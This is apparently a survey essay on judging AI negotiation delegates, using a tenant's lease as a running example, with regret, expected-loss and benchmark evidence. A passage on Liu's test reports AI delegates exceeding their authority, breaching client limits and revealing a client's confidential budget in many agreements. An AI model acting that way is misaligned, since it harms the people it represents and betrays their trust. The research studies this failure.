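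With the witness-based questions described earlier, the minimax regret in the car-rental problem began at about 18% of the utility of the best car, fell below 2% after 80 questions and was almost zero after 160. In the housing problem, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. The full calculation took an average of 83 seconds per question for the car rentals, but stopping each calculation after five seconds didn't make the questions any less useful. One of the other methods, which chose questions mainly to lower the upper limit for the most promising option, made almost no progress.

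This answers the charge of pessimism well if the user is patient. The worst case is bad only because of what she hasn't said, so she can improve it by saying more. But few people would answer 80 questions about a lease. The interviews in Anthropic's Project Deal took less than ten minutes, and the tenant in the example made only two remarks. Boutilier and colleagues accept that 160 questions may be too many for ordinary consumer choices but consider the number reasonable when the stakes are high. When the instructions are as short as the tenant's, the worst case remains a pessimistic measure.

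### What simulated users can't show

The simulated users never made mistakes. Boutilier and colleagues did not model people who contradict themselves, react to the wording of a question, or work out what they want while answering. They say researchers still need to test the method with real users.

A wrong answer would also be hard to notice in their set-up. Each question asks about the middle of the range that is still possible, so either answer fits everything the user has said before. False answers can reduce the calculated regret just as quickly as true ones, but the figure is then no longer an upper limit on what the user could lose.

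Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, warn that a wrong answer can exclude the user's true preferences and lead to an "abysmal" recommendation. Suppose the tenant cares only about rent but misunderstands a question and agrees that rent should carry at most half the weight. Deal 3 then becomes the minimax deal, with a maximum regret of 2.5. If she signed it, her actual regret would be 40, sixteen times the supposed maximum, because she would pay $1,350 a month when she could have paid $1,150.

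Escamocher and colleagues deal with this by counting how many of the user's answers each set of weights contradicts. They keep the sets that contradict the fewest answers or only slightly more, then look for an option that is best under all of them. A judge could calculate maximum regret over the same sets. The result would usually be higher than if the judge trusted every answer, and one wrong answer would be less likely to make it drop sharply. Enough wrong answers could still rule out the user's true weights.

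The simulations also generated users from the program's own model, so their utility functions always had the form used in that model. Real tenants may not fit the model as well, and Boutilier and colleagues leave open how to find the right structure for a particular person's utility function.

### From choosing a deal to judging one

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) point out in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that knowing a user's preferences becomes more urgent as systems start to act for people instead of just making recommendations. Negotiating for someone also differs from recommending an option from a catalogue, because the other side has to agree. A customer can have any car the rental company offers, but a delegate can find out what a landlord will accept only by bargaining.

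A high maximum regret therefore doesn't prove that the delegate reasoned badly. Suppose the delegate asked for Deal 2 and the landlord refused, although he would have agreed a day later. The delegate might sensibly have believed him and signed Deal 1. A judge who knows the landlord was bluffing will still count Deal 2 as an alternative and give Deal 1 a maximum regret of 30.

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2004) applies regret to uncertainty about the other side. In its games, each player knows its own preferences but not the other players', and chooses the strategy with the smallest maximum regret over the preferences the others might have. A delegate could bargain well by this standard and still, with an unusual landlord, sign a lease with a high maximum regret for the tenant. To find out how well the delegate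 bargained, a judge would have to examine the negotiation as well as the lease.

The judge may also know more about the tenant than the delegate did. Suppose the delegate signed Deal 4, which has the lowest maximum regret given the tenant's two remarks. A week later, she tells the judge that rent should carry at most half the weight, which makes Deal 3 the minimax deal. The delegate now appears to have missed a better deal, even though it followed the minimax rule with the information it had. To assess the delegate, the judge should use only what the tenant had told it before it signed. Anything she says later can help the judge estimate her actual loss.

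### The floor and the excess

Even a delegate that makes no mistakes can have a score above zero. The tenant's remarks leave so much open that none of the four leases has a maximum regret below 10. A judge can allow for this by splitting Deal 1's score into two parts:

maximum regret of the signed deal = minimax regret + excess

30 = 10 + 20

The minimax regret is a *floor* set by the tenant's instructions and the available leases, regardless of which lease the delegate signed. The *excess* is the maximum regret that the delegate added by signing Deal 1 instead of Deal 4.

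The witness, the tenant who cares only about rent, would have gained at least the excess if the delegate had signed the minimax deal, Deal 4, instead of Deal 1. For her, Deal 1 is 30 points worse than the best lease. Deal 4 is at most 10 points worse than the best lease for any tenant consistent with the instructions, so it must be at least 20 points better for her than Deal 1. In this example it is exactly 20 points better, which is $100 a month in rent. The same reasoning applies to any signed deal and its witness.

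The excess is the delegate's fault if it knew that all four leases were available and had only the two remarks to go on, because it could then have done the calculation and signed Deal 4. It has a good excuse if it had no way of finding out that the landlord would accept Deal 4.

Another possible excuse is that the delegate had reason to think the tenant cared about more than rent. If she had said so, the judge should add her statement to the constraints and recalculate the score. If the delegate was only guessing from what most tenants want, it was gambling on her behalf. The gamble may have been a good one, and a judge who wants to reward good gambles would do better to score expected loss.

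The floor isn't always the tenant's fault either, since the delegate could have asked her another question. Viappiani and Boutilier rate a question by the highest minimax regret that any answer could leave. Suppose the delegate asks whether rent should carry at most half the weight. If she says yes, the floor falls from 10 to 2.5. If she says no, it stays at 10. The question therefore guarantees no improvement, but it takes a few seconds and might lower the floor a lot.

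A delegate that asks the question, hears yes and signs Deal 3 has a maximum regret of 2.5, while one that signs Deal 4 without asking has a maximum regret of 10. Both have an excess of zero. Scoring only the excess would therefore give delegates no incentive to ask useful questions, but scoring only maximum regret would give a delegate a bad score when its principal refused to answer. It is better to report both numbers and whether the delegate had a chance to ask.

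### Asking the principal about the witness

The tenant can check the score without following the calculation. The judge only has to describe the witness, in this case someone who would accept the longest tie-in and the worst moving date to save a dollar in rent. The tenant can then say whether she is anything like that person.

VIP Analysis makes such checks easy by displaying, for any pair of options the user selects, the weights that give one its largest advantage over the other. In the nuclear example, one of the two leading sites could beat the other by at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. That happened when cost had all the weight and human health had none. Dias suggests that a user who finds such weights unacceptable should add more constraints.

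Witnesses are often this extreme because the worst case lies at a corner of the possible weights. The tenant will probably say that she cares about more than rent, but this may not help the delegate much. If she says only that rent should carry at most nine-tenths of the weight, Deal 1's maximum regret falls from 30 to 23.5, which is still more than twice Deal 4's.

She may find it easier to compare two leases than to think about weights. The judge can ask whether she would rather have Deal 1 or Deal 2, the rival that produced the score of 30. If she prefers Deal 1, she can't be the witness, and Deal 1's maximum regret falls to 10. If she prefers Deal 2, the delegate signed a worse lease for her than another that was available. She might prefer Deal 2 only slightly, though, so her answer doesn't show that she lost the full 30 points. Boutilier and colleagues suggested the same kind of comparison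 for choosing what to ask a user next, and expected it to work well, but did not test it.

A tenant may also defend a lease simply because it is the one she has. The judge can reduce this risk by showing her both leases before she learns which one the delegate signed.

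## The case for averaging the loss, or for only ruling out inferior deals

Deal 1 has a maximum regret of 30 because the tenant might care about nothing but rent, though few tenants are like that. If every part of her triangle of possible weights is equally likely, her regret from Deal 1 is above 20 in less than 7% of it. A judge who doesn't want such an unlikely case to determine the score can average her regret over the whole triangle. A more lenient judge can pass the delegate as long as she would have chosen the lease under at least one set of weights in the triangle.

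### Averaging the loss

Bayesians represent uncertainty with probabilities. A Bayesian judge puts a probability distribution on the consistent utilities and scores the signed deal by its *expected loss*, which is its average regret under that distribution:

EL(x) = E[utility of the best alternative] − E[u(x)]

E is the average over the consistent utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The best alternative can be a different lease for each utility function.

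A deal's average utility, E[u(x)], is easy to find when utilities are additive, because it equals the deal's utility at the average weights. If every part of the triangle is equally likely, the average weights are the mean of its three corners. That gives 11/18 for rent, 5/18 for flexibility and 2/18 for the date. Deal 4's average utility is then (80 × 11 + 50 × 5 + 20 × 2) / 18 = 65.

Decision analysts call these *rank-order centroid weights*. With n ranked issues, the issue in place i gets the weight

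w(i) = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, found that the rank-order centroid formula turns a ranking into weights more accurately than the other formulas they tested.

A tenant who always got the lease that suited her best would have an average utility of 67.7. Subtracting each lease's average utility from 67.7 gives the expected losses below.

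| Lease | Average utility | Expected loss | Share of the triangle where it is best | Lowest utility | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1, signed | 60 | 7.7 | 7% | 60 | 30 |
| Deal 2 | 63.9 | 3.8 | 37% | 46.7 | 15 |
| Deal 3 | 60 | 7.7 | 30% | 50 | 40 |
| Deal 4 | 65 | 2.7 | 26% | 50 | 10 |

Deal 4 has both the lowest expected loss and the lowest maximum regret. Deals 1 and 3 have the same expected loss, but Deal 3 has the higher maximum regret because it is so bad for a tenant who cares only about rent. Deal 3 still matches Deal 1 on average because it suits many of the other tenants much better.

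### Why the alternatives cancel out

Suppose two judges disagree about which leases the landlord would have accepted. They will usually calculate different expected losses for Deal 1. However, if they use the same probabilities, they will always agree on how much worse it is than Deal 4. For any two deals x and y:

EL(x) − EL(y) = (E[best] − E[u(x)]) − (E[best] − E[u(y)]) = E[u(y)] − E[u(x)]

The expected losses of two deals differ by the same amount as their average utilities, because the average utility of the best alternative appears in both losses and cancels. For Deals 1 and 4, the difference is 65 − 60 = 5, whatever other deals are on the list.

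For example, if the landlord would never have agreed to Deal 2, the average utility of the best lease falls from 67.7 to 66.5. The expected losses of Deals 1 and 4 fall to 6.5 and 1.5, so the gap between them is still 5. But the gap between their maximum regrets halves, from 20 to 10. With other lists of deals, a change like this can reverse how two deals rank by maximum regret.

This is a big practical advantage, because a judge often can't find out what the landlord would have accepted. A judge can rank two delegates that bargained for the same tenant without listing any alternatives. The judge still needs the list to decide whether an expected loss of 7.7 reflects a serious mistake. The proof also depends on the probabilities and scores staying the same when the list changes. If a much cheaper flat appears and the judge stretches the rent scale to include it, the judge has to recalculate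 the averages.

### Where the probabilities come from

Boutilier and colleagues objected that probabilities over utility functions are hard to justify. The lease shows that a lot can depend on those probabilities, even when a judge tries to assume nothing.

Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, describe two ways in which people might arrive at their weights. A tenant could divide 100 points among the three issues. She could also rate each issue separately on any scale she likes, and an analyst would then divide each rating by the total. A judge who knows only her ranking could reasonably treat all divisions of the 100 points as equally likely, or all sets of ratings. The two assumptions sound equally neutral, but they give different average weights:

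- Dividing points: 0.61 for rent, 0.28 for flexibility and 0.11 for the date.
- Separate ratings: 0.52, 0.32 and 0.15.

Assuming divided points gives the centroid weights, which favour Deal 4. Assuming separate ratings instead makes Deal 3 the best lease on average, at 61.4 against 61.1 for Deal 4, and Deal 2 drops from second place to last. Nothing the tenant said supports one assumption over the other.

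Choosing the wrong one of the top two leases would make little difference to her, since they are only 0.3 points apart. The assumption about how tenants form their preferences matters more for judging the delegate. Deal 1 is 5 points worse than Deal 4 under one assumption and 1.1 points worse under the other, so most of the delegate's apparent mistake depends on which assumption the judge uses.

A Bayesian can reply that a judge should use data instead of guessing. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (Burk and Nehring, 2023) compared the weights from eight formulas with a large sample of weights from real decisions. The sum reciprocal method came closest on average. Another formula, which makes each weight 0.716 times the one before, did just as well on three of the four measures. The centroid weights did relatively poorly.

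Both successful formulas spread the weight more evenly than the centroid does, which helps Deal 1. With three issues, the sum reciprocal method gives weights of about 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17. Deals 3 and 4 then tie at 60.4, barely ahead of Deal 1 at 60. The constant-ratio formula gives 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, which makes Deal 3 worth 60.6, Deal 1 worth 60 and Deal 4 only 56.6. A judge who took the constant-ratio weights as the average would conclude that the delegate did better by signing Deal 1 than it would have by signing the minimax deal.

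That seriously challenges the score of 30, although the people in the sample were not choosing this tenant's flat. A judge who scores many delegates could collect weights from similar tenants. The judge wouldn't need to estimate the whole distribution of weights, because with additive utilities the average difference in utility between two deals depends only on the average weights.

Expected loss is still an estimate, and it can rise as the tenant says more. If she adds that rent should carry at least half the weight, and the remaining possibilities are equally likely, Deal 1's expected loss rises from 7.7 to more than 9, while its maximum regret stays at 30. Extra information can also make an estimate less accurate. In *Deriving rankings from incomplete preference information*, Vetschera (2014) simulated people who compared pairs of options truthfully, and found that an additional answer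 quite often had this effect.

### Failing only the deals that no consistent tenant would choose

A judge who distrusts both averages and worst cases can check whether the signed deal is *possibly optimal*, meaning best among the alternatives under at least one consistent utility. Deal 1 is possibly optimal because it is the best deal for a tenant who gives half the weight to rent and a quarter each to flexibility and the date.

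To run the test, the judge looks for the weights at which the deal does best against its closest rival:

best margin of x = max over u in U of the smallest u(x) − u(x′) among the rivals x′

The deal passes if this margin is zero or more. A single linear programme finds the margin by making a number t as large as possible while keeping x at least t points ahead of every rival. For Deal 1, the margin is 2.5 at the weights just given.

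The argument for this test is that it is fair to the delegate. The tenant could have told the delegate more and didn't. If the delegate signed a lease that would have been the best choice for someone who gave the same instructions, it is hard to say the delegate disobeyed her. A judge who fails the delegate anyway is relying on preferences the tenant never stated.

The test catches some mistakes that are easy to miss. Suppose the delegate had signed a fifth lease, with scores of 65 for rent, 50 for flexibility and 45 for the date. No single rival is better for every consistent tenant. Deal 1, for instance, is worse for someone who cares only about rent. But a lease with the average of Deal 1's and Deal 4's scores (70, 55 and 40) would be better than the fifth lease at all three corners, and so everywhere in the triangle. So at any consistent weights, Deal 1 or Deal 4 must be better than the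 fifth lease, which means the delegate made a mistake even though nobody can say which of the two it should have signed.

The test rejects exactly those deals that no Bayesian who accepts the tenant's remarks could defend, whatever probabilities she used. When utilities are additive, the average of any weights consistent with those remarks is also consistent, so a deal that is never best at consistent weights can't have the lowest expected loss under any distribution over them. If a deal is best at some consistent weights, a Bayesian who was certain of those weights would choose it.

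This test ignores the size of gains and losses. The fifth lease fails with a maximum regret of 25, while Deal 1, with 30, passes because one tenant gains 2.5 points from it, even though another loses 30. All four original leases pass, so a judge who used only this test couldn't distinguish a delegate that signed Deal 4 from one that signed Deal 1. When instructions are short, a delegate can pass by signing almost any lease that is good in some respect.

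A judge could make the test stricter by asking how often a deal is best. Vetschera describes methods that measure the share of the possible weights under which each option comes first. Deal 1's share is only 7%. However, a share of the triangle is a probability only if equal areas are equally likely, so the judge again faces the problem of choosing probabilities. The stricter test also favours Deal 2, which is best for more tenants than any other lease but does so badly for the rest that its average is lower than Deal 4's.

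### Scoring a deal by its lowest utility

The more cautious rule that Savage criticised scores each lease by its lowest utility for any consistent tenant. The best lease is Deal 1 under that rule and Deal 4 under maximum regret.

Vayanos and colleagues treat the two as alternative goals for a system that recommends policies to a homeless services agency. They find that the choice of goal affects even which questions the system should ask.

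Scoring a deal by its lowest utility makes sense for someone who needs a guaranteed minimum. If walking away would be worth 55 points to the tenant whatever her weights are, Deal 1 is the only lease that is certain to be better for her than no deal. The score can also be calculated from the signed lease alone, without a list of alternatives.

That makes it a poor way to judge a delegate, though. Like any score based on utility alone, it gives no credit for bargaining well in a bad market.

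### Testing the rules on random decisions

Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, tested four of these rules on simulated decisions. Each problem had 5, 10 or 15 issues and between 5 and 50 options. A computer gave every option random scores, then drew a set of "true" weights uniformly from all those that fitted a given ranking of the issues. The rules used the scores and the ranking but not the weights. The test covered 15 combinations of issue and option numbers, with 5,000 problems for each, or 75,000 in all.

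The table shows how often each rule picked the option that was best under the true weights, averaged over the problem sizes. The central value rule picks the option with the highest midpoint between its lowest and highest possible utility.

| Rule | Its choice among the four leases | Hit rate in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid weights | Deal 4 | 81% |
| Lowest utility | Deal 1 | 67% |
| Minimax regret | Deal 4 | 64% |
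| Central value | Deal 2 | 63% |

The centroid rule's choice was one of the two best options at least 90% of the time. Its hit rate rose slightly as the number of issues grew, while the other three rules got worse. Sarabando and Dias conclude that minimax regret is clearly worse than centroid weights for picking an option when people have ranked the issues.

This is good evidence against using minimax regret to find the best option, but weaker evidence against using maximum regret as a score. A choice that loses one point lowers a hit rate as much as a choice that loses thirty, and minimax regret is designed to avoid the larger loss. If the tenant's weights are drawn in the same way, always signing Deal 2 gets her best lease 37% of the time, against 26% for always signing Deal 4, even though Deal 4 loses less on average and in the worst case.

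Sarabando and Dias also point out that centroid weights don't show how much a person might lose. They suggest keeping only the options whose maximum regret is below some tolerance, and recommend 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 17% to 44% of problems, depending on their size, this left one or two options, which included the best one more than 90% of the time. In many other problems it left none. A low maximum regret was therefore a good sign, but a high one could mean only that the ranking fit too many different preferences for any option to be safe.

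### What the simulations assume

The centroid rule also had a built-in advantage, because Sarabando and Dias drew the true weights from a uniform distribution, whose average is the centroid. When weights are drawn this way, no rule that uses only the scores and the ranking can have a lower expected loss. They justify the uniform distribution by saying that a ranking gives no reason to think some of the weights that fit it are more likely than others.

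Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, warn that the results of such tests depend heavily on how the computer generates the true weights. In Lakmayer and Danielson's newer simulations, this choice determined which of two formulas did better. With twelve issues and twelve options, centroid weights found the best option 83% of the time when simulated people divided a fixed number of points, but 73% of the time when they rated each issue separately. A simpler formula, which makes the weights fall in equal steps, went from 73% to 88%.

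Lakmayer and Danielson also report that "linear programming" had a hit rate of about 8% on problems of this size, which is about what random choice among twelve options would achieve. The rule they tested picks the option with the highest utility under any consistent weights, which among the four leases is Deal 2. Their result therefore doesn't apply to maximum regret, although linear programmes can calculate that too.

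Averaging has more support when people compare whole options instead of ranking issues. In Vetschera's simulations, average weights usually reproduced the true ranking of the options slightly better than a single set of weights chosen from the middle of the possible ones. Wójcik's *Experimental analysis of the properties of models and decision support methods* (2024) found that the most robust recommendations came from methods that use a statistical analysis of the many preference models that fit a person's answers.

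Treating the scores as known is another simplification. A tenant may know that she prefers a three-month tie-in to a ten-month one without knowing by how much. When Sarabando and Dias gave the centroid rule only the order of the options on each issue, its hit rate fell from 76–88% to 70–78%. Their paper *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information* shows that averaging over all the scores that fit such an order gives equally spaced scores. Five rents would score 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, even if the two cheapest were only ten dollars apart.

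The computer also drew each option's scores independently, so some options scored well on nearly everything and others on almost nothing. Sarabando and Dias attribute part of the centroid rule's success to the many options that were worse than another under every consistent set of weights. Bargaining tends to remove such options, since a landlord who lowers the rent usually wants a longer tie-in or a better date in return. The remaining leases differ mainly in what the tenant gives up, so choosing among them depends more on the weights she never stated.

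## The case for scoring against a single utility function

A tester can avoid these disputes about averages and worst cases by writing down the principal's weights in advance, as is done in most current tests of AI negotiators. The delegate's score is then the share of the available value that it got.

### The share of the available value

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) has two kinds of task. In the calendar tasks, an AI assistant manages a user's calendar for one day and answers another AI agent's meeting request. The assistant starts with a function that gives each time slot's value to the user, between 0 and 1. The other agent has the opposite preferences, so the user's best slot is the other side's worst. At least three slots are free on both calendars, and the first request always clashes with something already on the user's calendar. In the marketplace tasks, an AI buyer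 haggles with an AI seller over the price of one product. The buyer knows the most its user would pay. The seller opens above that figure but has a secret minimum below it.

Microsoft calls the score Outcome Optimality. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, adapted both tasks for training and give the calendar score as a formula, where v is the user's value function and the best and worst slots come from those free on both calendars:

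score = [v(signed) − v(worst)] / [v(best) − v(worst)]

The same formula can be rearranged:

score = 1 − regret / [v(best) − v(worst)]

Outcome Optimality is therefore ordinary regret under one known utility function, divided by the range of values and subtracted from 1. The marketplace version uses prices, so in the earlier example of a car with a zone of possible agreement from $12,000 to $13,000, a price of $12,400 gives the buyer a score of 0.6.

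Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each against a copy of Gemini 3 Flash, in negotiations of at most ten rounds. Almost all of them ended in a deal, so a test that only counted completed tasks would have given the models nearly full marks. But in the marketplace all four models scored at or near zero, meaning they paid close to the most their users would accept. They did better in the calendar tasks, but their average was still below 0.5.

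Some models improved when Microsoft told them to consult every available source and push for the user's best outcome. This "defensive prompting" raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace, but hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

These results depend a lot on the set-up. GPT-4.1 scored near zero in Microsoft's version of the marketplace but 0.804 in the version that Hua and colleagues adapted, where the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.985. Something other than the model must explain most of the difference between GPT-4.1's two scores, such as the opponent, the prompts or the range of prices, so a score near zero in one simulated market doesn't show that a model can't haggle.

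A single number is also convenient for training. Hua and colleagues used scores like these as rewards for a four-billion-parameter model, and its marketplace score rose from 0.174 to 0.838. After training, 78% of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, up from 3%. A developer could also train a delegate on maximum regret, but would first have to decide what each simulated principal had said and which utility functions fit those statements.

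### How well could anyone have bargained?

A negotiator usually can't capture all the available value, because the other side wants some of it too. A fairer standard is what an excellent negotiator would have got from the same opponent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) can calculate this in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* because they programmed the opponent.

TERMS-Bench tests agents by having them haggle over a single price. The opponent has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A program uses these to decide each of the opponent's offers, and a language model only puts the offer into words. The agent under test knows its own reservation price and has to work out the rest. Its *surplus efficiency* is the share of the gap between the two reservation prices that it captures, or zero if the negotiation fails.

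Each of 13 AI agents played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no price that both sides could accept. All the agents except GPT-4o-mini closed more than 93% of the possible deals, but they differed widely in how much value they gained. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate, 99.9%, and a surplus efficiency of 0.522. Claude Opus 4.6 closed slightly fewer deals but had a surplus efficiency of 0.694. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.189, well below the 0.387 of a simple rule that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer.

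Zhang and colleagues then compare each agent with an *oracle*, a bargaining policy that a computer optimises for the programmed opponent. By this standard Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% of what was achievable. To find out why an agent falls short, they run it again with extra information. In one run they supply the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, and in another they reveal the traits themselves. The shortfall then splits into three parts:

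oracle − agent = (with probabilities − agent) + (with traits − with probabilities) + (oracle − with traits)

The parts on the right are the losses from poor inference, from uncertainty that would remain even after perfect inference, and from bargaining badly even with full information. For GPT-4o-mini, bad bargaining accounted for 98% of the gap. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities hardly helped, but revealing the opponent's traits to it closed the whole gap.

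Surprisingly, all 13 agents in the test also did worse against opponents whose messages gave honest clues to their stance than against opponents whose messages gave almost none, perhaps because friendly messages led the agents to concede too much. This would be hard to discover if the researchers didn't know the opponents' real intentions.

### What an outcome score leaves out

A delegate can get a good deal by accepting whatever comes first. Microsoft therefore adds a second score, Due Diligence, which is the proportion of a delegate's choices that match those of a simple rule-based negotiator. That negotiator gathers the relevant information, opens with the user's best option and concedes only after trying better ones. Microsoft then splits the runs at 0.5 on each score:

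| | Due Diligence below 0.5 | Due Diligence 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome Optimality 0.5 or above | Lucky | Robust |
| Outcome Optimality below 0.5 | Negligent | Ineffective |

In the calendar tasks, every model was robust more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90% of its runs. In the marketplace, GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of its runs, while the other three models were ineffective in about 90% of theirs. All four got poor prices, but GPT-4.1 hardly tried to get better ones, while the others tried and failed. These failures need different remedies, and a developer could not tell which one was needed from a score based only on the signed deal.

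*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* measures the process more finely, using AI agents that negotiate ten terms of a car purchase. After each offer, the paper calculates how far the agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted and how far it moved towards its own top priorities, since a good trade does both. When only the seller was told what the buyer cared about, it used the information mainly to accommodate the buyer, whose utility rose while the seller's fell. Final agreements also depended much more on the first price mentioned than on either side's preferences.

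A delegate can fail in other ways that matter even if the deal is good. Suppose it tells the landlord the highest rent that the tenant can afford. If the landlord then demands exactly that rent, the tenant's regret will be high and an outcome score will reflect the mistake, but it won't if the landlord doesn't take advantage. Microsoft's guide to running its tests, *Running benchmarks*, lists protecting confidential information as a separate thing to evaluate.

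The test in *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) is devoted to such failings and based on duties that human agents owe their clients under American law. A delegate must not accept terms below the client's limit, exceed its authority, reveal confidences, mislead the client or neglect available remedies. Liu checks these duties by applying fixed rules to a log of each negotiation. The client sets a limit and a higher threshold. The delegate may accept an offer above the threshold by itself, but must ask first if the offer falls between the two. In 30% of situations the client tightens the limit partway through.

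The test has 1,764 scenarios, in which delegates deal with landlords, insurers, hospital billing offices and others. A *faithful success* requires reaching the right outcome, which is sometimes no deal, without breaching the client's limit, exceeding the delegate's authority or revealing confidential information. Across 17 open-weight models, the rate of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A careful rule-based program reached 92%, so the scenarios weren't impossible. Of the 13,755 agreements the models made, 48% involved at least one breach, and 29% of those with breaches still left the client better off than her limit. A score based only on outcomes would have counted these as gains.

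The models revealed the client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In a billing dispute, one delegate said that its client would take no less than $145, and the company settled at exactly $145. To measure the effect of such remarks, Liu kept the careful program's messages the same but added a sentence to each that revealed the limit. The program's average share of the achievable gain fell from 0.70 to zero. That is close to a worst case, because Liu programmed the other side to exploit any limit it learned, and current AI counterparts often fail to do so. The models also had at most 120 billion parameters and mostly ran with their reasoning switched off, so stronger delegates may behave better.

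Liu's checks have an advantage for a principal like the tenant because a judge can tell whether the delegate revealed her budget or signed without permission even if nobody knows her weights. Due Diligence is harder to apply in her case, because a judge who doesn't know which lease is best for her can't tell whether the delegate opened with it.

### Partial instructions and a hidden utility function

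Researchers in automated negotiation have long studied delegates that know only part of what their users want. They usually give the simulated user a complete utility function, show the delegate some of it, and score the result against the complete function.

Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues, in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, give a delegate the user's ranking of a few possible deals. The delegate uses a linear programme to estimate how many points each setting of each issue contributes. For every pair in which the user prefers deal o to deal o′, the programme has a constraint:

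u(o) − u(o′) + z ≥ 0, with z ≥ 0

Here z is the amount by which the estimate contradicts the user. The programme minimises the total of these contradictions, with the utility of the user's favourite deal set to 1. If the total can't reach zero, the user must have made a mistake or have preferences that the additive model can't describe.

If the user's statements are consistent, however, every utility function that fits them has a total of zero. The programme ranks them equally, so the solver returns whichever one it finds. For the tenant's two remarks, it could return the corner where only rent counts. A delegate that relied on this estimate would sign Deal 2 with no indication that Deal 3 might have suited her much better.

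This problem shrinks as the user says more about their preferences. Tsimpoukis and colleagues tested the method on energy trades between neighbours, with 7,203 possible deals. Given a ranking of 50 deals, a delegate using the estimated utility function planned almost the same offers as one using the true function. The differences in utility added up to 0.12 over 180 rounds, compared with 2.56 for a simpler way of scoring the ranking. However, few people would rank 50 deals before looking for a flat.

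Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, let the delegate decide when another question is worth the bother. It estimates how much the answer would improve the deal it expects to get:

value of a question = expected utility after the answer − expected utility without asking

The delegate checks only whether this value outweighs the disturbance to the user. The example can be adapted to renting a flat. Lease X is worth 0.7 to the tenant, and the landlord will accept it with probability 0.8. Lease Y is worth somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the landlord will accept it with probability 0.5. The delegate can propose one lease and, if the landlord refuses, propose the other.

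If the delegate asks her nothing, it should propose Y first, because Y's average value is 0.75. The expected utility is then 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.655. The delegate could instead ask whether Y is worth more than 0.75 to her. If she says yes, Y should still come first, and the expected utility is 0.7175. If she says no, Y's average value falls to 0.625, so X should come first, and the expected utility is 0.6225. The two answers are equally likely, so asking gives an average of 0.67, a gain of 0.015. The gain is small because only a no would change which deal the delegate proposes first.

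In simulated negotiations over laptops, flights and the division of a fixed sum, this method beat asking the questions that would reduce uncertainty the most. It also did significantly better than asking nothing whenever the penalty for asking a question was less than 6% of the highest possible utility. Baarslag and Kaisers scored every delegate on the user's true utility, which the delegate never saw.

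An international contest for negotiating agents, ANAC, adopted similar rules for one of its leagues in 2020. Each agent received a partial ranking of the possible deals and could pay to have another deal placed in it. Its score was the user's true utility minus what it had paid. Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald (2021), in *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, report the results of the five finalists:

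| Agent | True utility | Cost of questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 |
| Hamming agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 |
| Shine agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 |
| AgentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 |
| ANGEL party | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 |

AgentKT, which Ninagawa and colleagues designed, got the best deals but came fourth because it asked a fixed number of questions regardless of how much information it already had. Two finalists asked no questions. The designers conclude that the initial rankings already contained enough information, but they don't expect this to be true in general.

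Penalizing questions is a sensible idea that a test based on maximum regret could borrow. Without a penalty, the best strategy would be to question the tenant for hours.

Newer tests replace the ranking with conversation. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a language model plays a decision-maker who has a table of utilities but expresses them only through comments on the solutions that an AI agent proposes. The researchers then use the table to score the resulting solution.

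### Learning the utility function first

If vague instructions are the problem, the obvious remedy is to make them precise before the negotiation. The delegate can then bargain using known weights, and the judge can score it against the same ones.

Zilberstein and colleagues did this for the allocation of donated hearts in the United States. They asked people to compare the overall results of possible allocation systems instead of choosing between individual patients. They described each system with six figures, including the years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the share of disadvantaged patients who got a transplant. Participants could choose either system or say that they were too close to call.

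The software asked questions in two phases. In the first, each answer ruled out part of the space of possible weights, and the software chose questions that split the remaining space near its middle, so that either answer would rule out a large part. This works quickly at the start but can stall, so after 30 questions the software changed its method. It took millions of imaginary systems, each scaled so that the squares of its six scores add up to 1. A person's favourite among such systems is the one whose scores are in the same proportions as her weights, so finding it reveals her weights. The software asked her to compare small samples of these systems and discarded every system that her answers ruled out. There is a proven limit on the expected number of questions in this phase.

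The 26 participants who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded people who gave up, after about eight questions, so the average covers only those willing to finish.

Each participant then answered ten new questions chosen at random. The learned weights predicted 76% of these answers exactly. The figure rose to 91% when predictions also counted as correct if the two systems differed by no more than 0.1 in estimated utility, so most of the errors were on close calls. Language models that read the participants' earlier answers and written explanations did no better. Among participants who had written explanations, the weights predicted 82% of the answers and the best language model predicted 79%.

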